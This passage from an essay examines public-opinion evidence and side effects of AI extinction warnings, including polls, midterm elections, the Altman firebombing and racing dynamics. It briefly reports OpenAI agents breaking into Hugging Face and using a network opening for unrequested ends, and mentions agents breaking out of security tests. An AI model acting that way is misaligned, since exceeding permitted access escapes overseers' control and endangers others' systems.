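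Other pollsters asked about the danger that same month. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, including 17% who called it "almost certain". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people worry AI models will act on their own to harm people.

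These polls all show widespread worry, but none of them can measure how much it grew that month, because a single poll has no earlier result for comparison.

### How the wording changes the answer

A question about "concern" is ambiguous, so the 73% includes both people who are concerned because they think extinction is likely and people who are concerned because it would be terrible, however unlikely.

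People also say yes when pollsters ask about other threats. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62% said the same about an act of God and 25% about an alien invasion. A pollster who asks only about AI cannot tell how much of the result reflects views about AI and how much comes from people who readily agree that the world might end.

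*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026), from the website Our World in Data, compares five American surveys of general attitudes to AI. The research group Pew offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited" or similar, which 37% of its respondents chose. Another 52% were more concerned than excited, and only 9% were more excited. Quinnipiac's March poll asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34% said more good. That is almost four times Pew's 9%, but many people with mixed feelings choose a middle answer if one is offered and otherwise pick a side. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so that finding does not depend on any one wording.

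The choice of answers matters even more in polls about policy. When Politico offered two positions, 48% said AI is already good enough and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose slowing down. A campaigner for a halt can accurately quote the 48%, and an opponent the 30%. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow AI down rather than stop it. Slowing down has much broader support than the halt MIRI demands, which falls short of a majority in both the Politico and Quinnipiac polls.

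Pollsters also differ in how they find respondents. Roser includes only surveys that start from randomly chosen addresses or telephone numbers, and leaves out online panels that anyone can join. One such online poll suggested that one in five young American adults thought the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%. YouGov's panel is made up of volunteers, and the company adjusts the sample to match the population, so its figure of 61% for liberals could be several points too high or too low. The change since 2023 is more reliable because the same kind of error probably affects both years.

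### Worried, but about other things first

People who say they are concerned about AI risk may not think about it much. In December 2025, 75% of Britons told YouGov they were concerned AI could pose a threat to humanity. A year earlier, Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) had asked people to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. An estimated 9% named AI, about as many as named natural disasters, while 58% named climate change and 42% named nuclear weapons.

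Both results can be right. An open question comes closer to measuring salience, though even that survey had already asked people to think about extinction. A stricter test is to ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, without mentioning extinction or technology.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press and NORC poll with the same difficulty. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also gave high importance to the environment and economic growth. Respondents did not have to choose among these goals, as a legislature with limited time does.

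Polls about a hypothetical AI disaster may also underestimate how strongly people would react to a real one. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take "a crisis" to make AI more salient to the public. His colleague Lakshya Jain compared the issue with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022.

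### A party gap appears

For years, surveys found little difference between the parties over AI. Eom and colleagues found almost none in October 2025, but they asked whether AI poses at least some risk to society. More than 80% of both parties said yes, which left little room for a gap. That same month, Clearer Thinking also found no significant effect of political alignment on concern about AI, but its sample was small, at 403 people. If a third of them were liberal and a third conservative, chance alone could produce or hide a gap of about 12 points on a yes-or-no question.

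Polls from 2026 that ask about the size or seriousness of the risk show a gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found the widest gap when it asked whether the risks of AI are very serious.

| Poll | Answer | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI | 56% of Democrats | 49% of Republicans | 7 |
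| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause development | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | 14 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Risks are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |

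President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and argued against slowing down. His supporters may be following him, as Republicans may have followed George W. Bush on the climate, and liberals may have become more worried partly because he isn't. The partisan gap predates September's warnings, since Pew found in June that Democrats were more worried. Earlier in the year, YouGov also asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and found 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned.

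The partisan split over AI risk is still much smaller than the one over climate change. Most Trump voters see at least a moderate risk to humanity, and Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI. Campaigners who want to keep Republican support have less time than they seemed to have in 2025. National averages will not show whether they are losing it, because overall concern can rise while concern among one party's voters does not change.

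### Why September's figures don't prove that warnings worked

Polls in the three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 found a lot of fear. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July, and Quinnipiac's report begins by mentioning recent warnings about rogue agents. Anyone who became more frightened that summer may therefore have been reacting to what AI systems did rather than to what people said about them.

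Other worries were growing too. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern with AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* (2026) reported that 54% of British adults were worried about employment in June, up 13 points in a year. YouGov also reported growing worry about AI in Britain that September. People in many American towns were fighting over data centres. People who dislike AI for any of these reasons may find a warning about extinction easier to believe.

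Using AI may also affect how concerned people are. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users may be more worried because they have seen what the tools can do, or because people who try new technology may also read more about its dangers. Use has grown since 2023, so concern might have increased somewhat without any campaign.

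Opinions of AI may have changed less over the summer than the headlines implied. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, 53% did, which is no real change. The question is about daily life, so it could miss a new fear of extinction, but the results show that the incidents and warnings did not make people more negative about AI in general.

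It may not even be possible to divide the credit neatly. Suppose that researchers could somehow show people only the warning, only the break-in, both, or neither, and that the share who were very concerned came out as follows. The numbers are invented:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| **No break-in** | 40% | 42% |
| **Break-in** | 44% | 52% |

The warning alone adds two points and the break-in alone adds four, but together they add twelve. The extra six points appear only when people get both, because the break-in makes the warning believable and the warning explains why the break-in matters. Engagious found a hint of this in its dial tests, where an account of the Hugging Face attack made talk of catastrophe more convincing.

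### A design that could separate the causes

A survey experiment can fill in that table with real numbers. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about an incident, a warning from an insider, both, or an unrelated subject. Other groups could read about jobs or data centres. The experiment would work best soon after a new incident, before most people have heard of it. The researchers should question everyone again two months later. The results would show how each message can affect readers' opinions, but not how much each one changed national opinion.

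A campaign could measure whether it changed minds by delaying its advertisements in some cities. It could sort forty cities into similar pairs and toss a coin to decide which city in each pair gets the advertisements first. Pollsters would question random samples in all forty before and after the first advertisements run, then compare the two groups of cities, as Jacobsen compared places near and far from the cinemas showing Al Gore's film. If concern rose by eight points in cities with the advertisements and five in the others, the campaign added three points, and other events, such as news about a rogue AI, added five. Jacobsen could not choose which places had the film, whereas a coin toss would ensure that the two groups of cities differed only by chance.

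The difficulty is the number of interviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, by the usual statistical standard, researchers need roughly this many people in each group when opinion is near 50%:

people per group ≈ 3.92 ÷ (effect)²

Detecting a three-point difference takes about 4,400 people in each group. If only one person in ten sees the advertisements, and those who do move by ten points, the average across the city moves by only one point. Detecting that takes about 39,000 people in each group, and more still because people in the same city tend to resemble each other. An organisation that can't afford this could instead recruit volunteers and randomly show half of them its video and the other half an unrelated one. Detecting a ten-point effect among people who watch takes only about 390 in each group, though volunteers may pay more attention than people scrolling on their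 phones.

Neither method can measure the effect of an unplanned event, such as a resignation, but a poll that interviews a few hundred people every day can help. If an insider resigns on a Tuesday, researchers can compare Monday's respondents with Wednesday's, and little else will have changed between them. The Politico poll began five days after Coxon's posts, so it has no "before" group. Running a daily poll all year is expensive, but several organisations could share one, and all would benefit from knowing what moved opinion and how quickly the effect faded.

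### Searches, sign-ups and letters

What people do is usually better evidence than what they tell a pollster, as Battiston and colleagues found with their petitions.

Search data are free and show unprompted interest, but they are easy to misread. Google Trends scores the busiest moment in a period as 100 and everything else relative to it, rather than reporting the number of searches. One large spike can therefore make years of steady interest look negligible. The near-zero scores for "AI regulation" that Trippenbach and colleagues found before August 2025 show that interest was much lower than it later became, but not that nobody was interested. It is also possible that someone who searches for "AI extinction" is looking for reasons not to believe in it.

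Sign-ups and letters to legislators take a little more effort, and campaigns can trace them by giving each video or article its own link. The useful figures are how many different people acted, compared with a normal week, and how many were still active a few months later. A total of 2,000 emails doesn't show whether the senders were new to the subject or already on the campaign's mailing list. Campaign groups must have such figures for September 2026, when millions of people read that AI company staff feared for everyone's lives, but none seems to have published them. They would show whether that attention led to action better than any poll could.

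### The midterm elections

In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the result. Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

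*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, which seems to support the second view. But the question named the issue, so it has the same weakness as asking people whether they are concerned. It also combined two subjects, and a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use may never have thought about extinction. The result also doesn't show that anyone would have voted differently without the issue.

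The campaign groups' record doesn't settle it either. Groups that wanted stricter rules or opposed the industry's influence spent $44.4 million, and industry-friendly ones spent $27.9 million. Two of the critical groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against ten candidates between them, all of whom lost. Gage warns that most of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. One, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so a Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, but one race is very little evidence.

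The Public First network, whose largest backer is Anthropic, offers a more useful comparison because it supported candidates from both parties. The Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost, as one would expect if party mattered far more than AI. Its money may still have helped the Republicans lose by less. To find out, someone would have to compare their results with those of similar Republicans who ran without its support.

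Voters gave their clearest verdict on data centres. They went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, each of which was about data centres alone. The places that held these votes probably already had stronger opposition than others. The results show that anger about AI's physical infrastructure can win elections, but not what voters think about superintelligence.

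The election may still lead to the laws that campaigners want. Hashim thinks a bill with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models could pass in early 2027, because Democrats need fewer Republican votes and members of Congress have less reason to fear the industry's money. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms. She is a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote one of the main AI bills, so she has an interest in reading the results this way. But legislators act on what they believe voters want, so if enough of them share her view, that may affect what passes more than whether analysts agree with it.

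If such a bill passes, campaigners will claim it as a success, and it will again be hard to tell how much they contributed. Researchers could interview the officials who wrote the bill, as Wittner did for the nuclear freeze, and ask whom they met, what they feared and when they changed their minds. They could also check which clauses appeared first in campaigners' proposals. But officials may misremember, and several groups often propose the same clause.

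### Beyond the United States

Almost all of these measurements are American, and most of the rest are British. British opinion has moved slowly. King's College London reports that the share of UK adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who see more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed that September's warnings, so British campaigners now have survey results from before and just after them.

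The two countries may not represent the rest of the world. In a Gallup poll of 37 countries, feelings about AI were more positive than negative in 34, and in 25, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). A warning that worries an American who already distrusts AI companies may sound strange to someone who expects AI to bring better medical care or a better job.

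This matters most to groups such as MIRI, whose proposed treaty would need support from many governments. A campaign that tests its message only on Americans could learn how to win a vote in Congress without learning what to say in other countries. But Gallup asked about AI in general, and a person can look forward to AI's help with daily life and also fear that it could cause human extinction. To find out how many people in those 34 countries feel both, pollsters would need to ask them the extinction question that YouGov asks Americans, in each local language, every year.

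## Side effects and objections

Polls about extinction measure the effect campaigners want, but warnings can have other effects. Critics say warnings about extinction from AI divert attention from the harm AI already does, advertise AI companies' products, frighten people without doing any good, and speed up the race to build superintelligence. Since April 2026, some have also blamed the warnings for violence.

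### Distraction from present harms

Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so attention to superintelligence leaves less of both for fraud and deepfakes, which already have victims. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the journal *Nature* made this case in a 2023 editorial, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, adds that a story about a rogue machine can let a careless company escape blame. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, many reports said the system had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that safeguards were off and engineers had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. But campaigners can say both that OpenAI was careless and that its agents used the opening for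 something nobody had asked them to do.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether extinction warnings distract individual readers from AI's immediate harms. The researchers ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

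The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. Participants still thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

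One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce some false alarms. If none of the effects were real, the number that would still pass the usual 5% test is about:

69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

After the researchers corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold. The larger third experiment did not find it again.

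A reader who sees a few headlines about extinction therefore probably doesn't stop caring about deepfakes. But participants in the experiments could rate every danger as serious, whereas an editor has to choose one story for the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, institutional agendas or regulators' attention. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into the fight over AI safety has polarised policymakers at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more of their attention. Testing her claim would require different data, such as counts of hearings and news stories on each subject before and after a burst of extinction coverage.

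A few signs suggest that nearer issues can keep attention despite warnings about extinction. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords considered the fears of extinction, called them exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. Two months after Jacob Coxon's resignation, American voters still voted against the industry in nearly all of November's local ballots on data centres. Neither case shows what would have happened without the warnings.

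### Warnings as advertising

Six days after Coxon resigned, Lennard (2026) asked in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* why three billionaires would agree that their own products might be too dangerous. She noted that they spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Whatever the executives believe, she wrote, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid discussing known harms. Ball suggested that alarm might even help sell AI, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful.

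This is a good reason to be wary of company heads, but many people who warn about extinction don't sell AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he spoke freely, and Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a ban that would destroy much of the leading companies' value. Ball himself thinks Coxon was acting in good faith. In a later essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. The industry has spread the story widely, but it did not invent it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the essay mentions, came out the year before OpenAI was founded.

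Some companies also behave as if the warnings hurt them. Angelo (2026) reports in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better* that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has called some of the public conversation about AI irresponsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes political funds backed by Meta and OpenAI that attack "doomers" for holding back American progress. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that OpenAI's agreements with its staff suggest the company is trying to restrict discussion of all harms, rather than using talk of extinction to distract from the others.

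The suspicion is harder to answer when it concerns donors. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety field's most influential funders, were early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz has also funded MIRI. The ban MIRI proposes would badly hurt Anthropic, but milder rules that only a large company can afford to follow might benefit it. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", told the Inquirer that many people in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt them. Campaign groups could reduce the suspicion by publishing their donors' stakes in AI companies, as sponsored creators disclose who paid them.

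### Science fiction and failed predictions

In 2023 the *Washington Post* described existential risk from AI as a hypothetical from "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". Grba (2025) makes the same charge at greater length in *Insidious Imaginaries*, tracing the idea through science fiction, quasi-religious hopes of transcending the body, and a small movement of philosophers and donors. He also says that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would emerge, and that there is no reason to think software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose.

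The last point misreads the argument, in which an AI seeks power only as a means to some other goal. Grba's complaint about how superintelligence would emerge was stronger in 2014, when few companies were trying to build it.

An idea that comes from fiction isn't necessarily false. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932, a year before he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might be possible.

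An uncertain risk can still warrant public discussion. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less evidence people need before they look into it. Someone who smells gas and puts the chance of a leak at 2% should still call an engineer, but shouldn't demolish the house. Similarly, a modest chance of catastrophe justifies safety tests and incident reports. A worldwide ban would do far more harm if the warning turned out to be wrong, so it needs a stronger case. Supporters of a ban answer that conclusive evidence may arrive only when it is too late to act.

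Failed predictions can make a warning less credible even when its reasoning was sound. Lehane complained that people had predicted "extreme things" that "haven't come to fruition". Angelo supports him by citing a survey of 6,000 executives, most of whom had seen little effect from AI on their operations. That evidence concerns forecasts about jobs, many of which company heads made, but the public may not remember who predicted what.

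How much a quiet decade should count against a forecaster depends on how confident the forecaster was. Suppose a listener gives equal credence to a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10% and to a sceptic who puts it at zero. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the listener's credence in the forecaster should become:

(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

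If the forecaster had said 95%, it should become:

(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 5%

A decade without catastrophe might do little to discredit Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10%, at least among people who remember the number. Many will remember only that an Anthropic researcher said AI could kill everyone. Campaigners can protect their credibility by also making smaller predictions that people can check sooner, such as that more AI agents will break out of security tests.

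### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses in San Francisco owned by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set fire to a driveway gate, and no one reported any injuries. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, alleges that the same man arrived at OpenAI's headquarters at about 5 a.m., hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas who was carrying kerosene and a document about AI.

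According to the complaint, the document said its author had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of other AI executives and investors. One of its three parts was about "our impending extinction". The suspect has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. At a hearing in July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). Maxwell (2026) reported in June, in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, that police were also looking into whether he had help.

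If he wrote the document, he feared extinction from AI and saw the attack as a response to it. A Substack account in his name had posted about the MIRI book, and he had posted 34 messages on a public chat server run by the protest group PauseAI. None of this shows whether he would have become violent without the warnings, or how much his illness contributed.

Lehane told the *San Francisco Standard* that putting such ideas into the world has "consequences", and criticised "doomers" for their dark view of humanity. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, wrote that doomers should look at "what they have helped incite", according to *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises AI alarm, made the most careful version of the charge. She told Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*) that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for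 a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence.

Warnings about extinction could plausibly lead to violence. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that violence against them is self-defence. When a message reaches tens of millions of people, even a one-in-ten-million reaction will happen a few times. But other messages about AI would also provoke violence. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers". Campaigners would therefore not remove the danger by talking about local harms instead of extinction.

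In *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, Wright (2026) argues that speakers are not morally responsible for violence they neither intended nor encouraged, but should still ask whether their words make it more likely. He also suggests that blocked political channels may contribute to violence as much as arguments about doom do. OpenAI's president had given $50 million to a political fund that opposes AI regulation, and a frightened person who learns of this may decide that lawful protest is useless.

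Campaign groups quickly condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. The president of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, thezvi wrote that violence would be immoral even if it worked, and that nothing does a cause more harm. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had held no role in the group and attended none of its events. Moderators had once warned him about an ambiguous message, and the group banned him after the attack. PauseAI also argued that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them frightened people act alone, with nobody to urge restraint.

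Two incidents show the limits of that defence. The suspect had also joined the online forum of another group, Stop AI, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says that it firmly said yes and that he then stopped posting, months before the attack. The rule kept violent talk off the forum but doesn't seem to have led anyone to check on him. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers reported that a Stop AI co-founder had threatened to murder people at its offices. He had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during an internal dispute, and the group has since said it removed him that year. Groups that recruit frightened people need a plan for members who start talking about violence, including when to call the police or a crisis service.

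### Distress and fatalism

Frightening people is a harm in itself, even if it also gets a law passed. There is little direct evidence about AI. Alkhalifah and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia about AI and existential anxiety. About 93% reported anxiety about life losing its meaning, and 96% reported fear of death. Such high figures probably reflect people's readiness to agree with a questionnaire as much as their state of mind. The study also had no comparison group and did not test whether anxious people had given up on doing anything about AI.

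Climate researchers have looked more closely at the link between anxiety and action. Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries. People who were more anxious about climate change had worse mental wellbeing in 31 of them. They were also more likely to take steps such as saving energy in 24 countries, but more likely to take part in environmental activism in only 12. This suggests that anxiety about a shared danger does not usually paralyse people, but is more reliably linked to feeling bad than to political action. The survey can't show whether anxiety leads to activism, since activists may become anxious because they read so much about the climate.

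Warnings about AI may cause hopelessness as well as anxiety. Mayer and Smith (2019) found that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to change their behaviour and less willing to pay to limit it. If the same is true of AI, the most harmful message is that superintelligence is both deadly and inevitable. The title of the MIRI book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this by making the deaths conditional, but a headline such as "AI will kill everyone" leaves out the condition.

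The fear-appeal model predicts that people need a remedy, but not everyone can use a political one. A 14-year-old who watches a video about extinction can't vote and may have nobody to discuss it with. Video-makers know roughly how old their viewers are, so those with many young viewers could leave out the most graphic scenarios and suggest someone to talk to. Nobody seems to have published a study that follows viewers of extinction videos for several months to see whether they sleep worse, give up on long-term plans or join a campaign. Any group that pays for such videos could fund one.

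### Did the warnings speed up the race?

People who warn about superintelligence also tell the world that it may be possible and would be enormously powerful. That power may attract an ambitious founder who ignores the warning. Some evidence for this comes from the history of the leading AI companies.

DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors, through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Elon Musk read Bostrom, worried that Google would control the technology, and helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a safer alternative. Former OpenAI staff who wanted more caution then founded Anthropic. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence, partly by getting Altman and others interested in it. Altman was teasing a critic, but he co-founded OpenAI and was in a position to know why it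 began.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* explains the later boom more simply, arguing that ChatGPT attracted investors and the boom then made more people worry. That is convincing for the years after 2022, when anyone could try ChatGPT, but it can't explain why people founded DeepMind and OpenAI years earlier. Still, Google had its own neural network team by 2011, and neural networks began winning image-recognition contests by wide margins in 2012. Large companies would probably have entered the race anyway, though perhaps with different leaders and later, and nobody can say how much later. The same warnings also produced most of the early research on making AI safe.

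The founders in these examples learned about superintelligence from conferences, books and private conversations rather than from mass campaigns. The objection therefore applies more to the field's old strategy of approaching elites than to its newer videos and films, which mostly reach people who can't start an AI company but can vote. By 2026 every large investor had heard of superintelligence, so another documentary is unlikely to give many of them the idea.

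A more serious concern is that warnings about superintelligence may encourage governments to race to build it. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. Its members had several reasons to want one, including rivalry with China, and there is no good evidence that safety campaigners persuaded them. But an official who hears that superintelligence would give one country control of the world has an obvious reason to build it first. MIRI gives officials less reason to race, because it warns that superintelligence would kill everyone, including whoever builds it.
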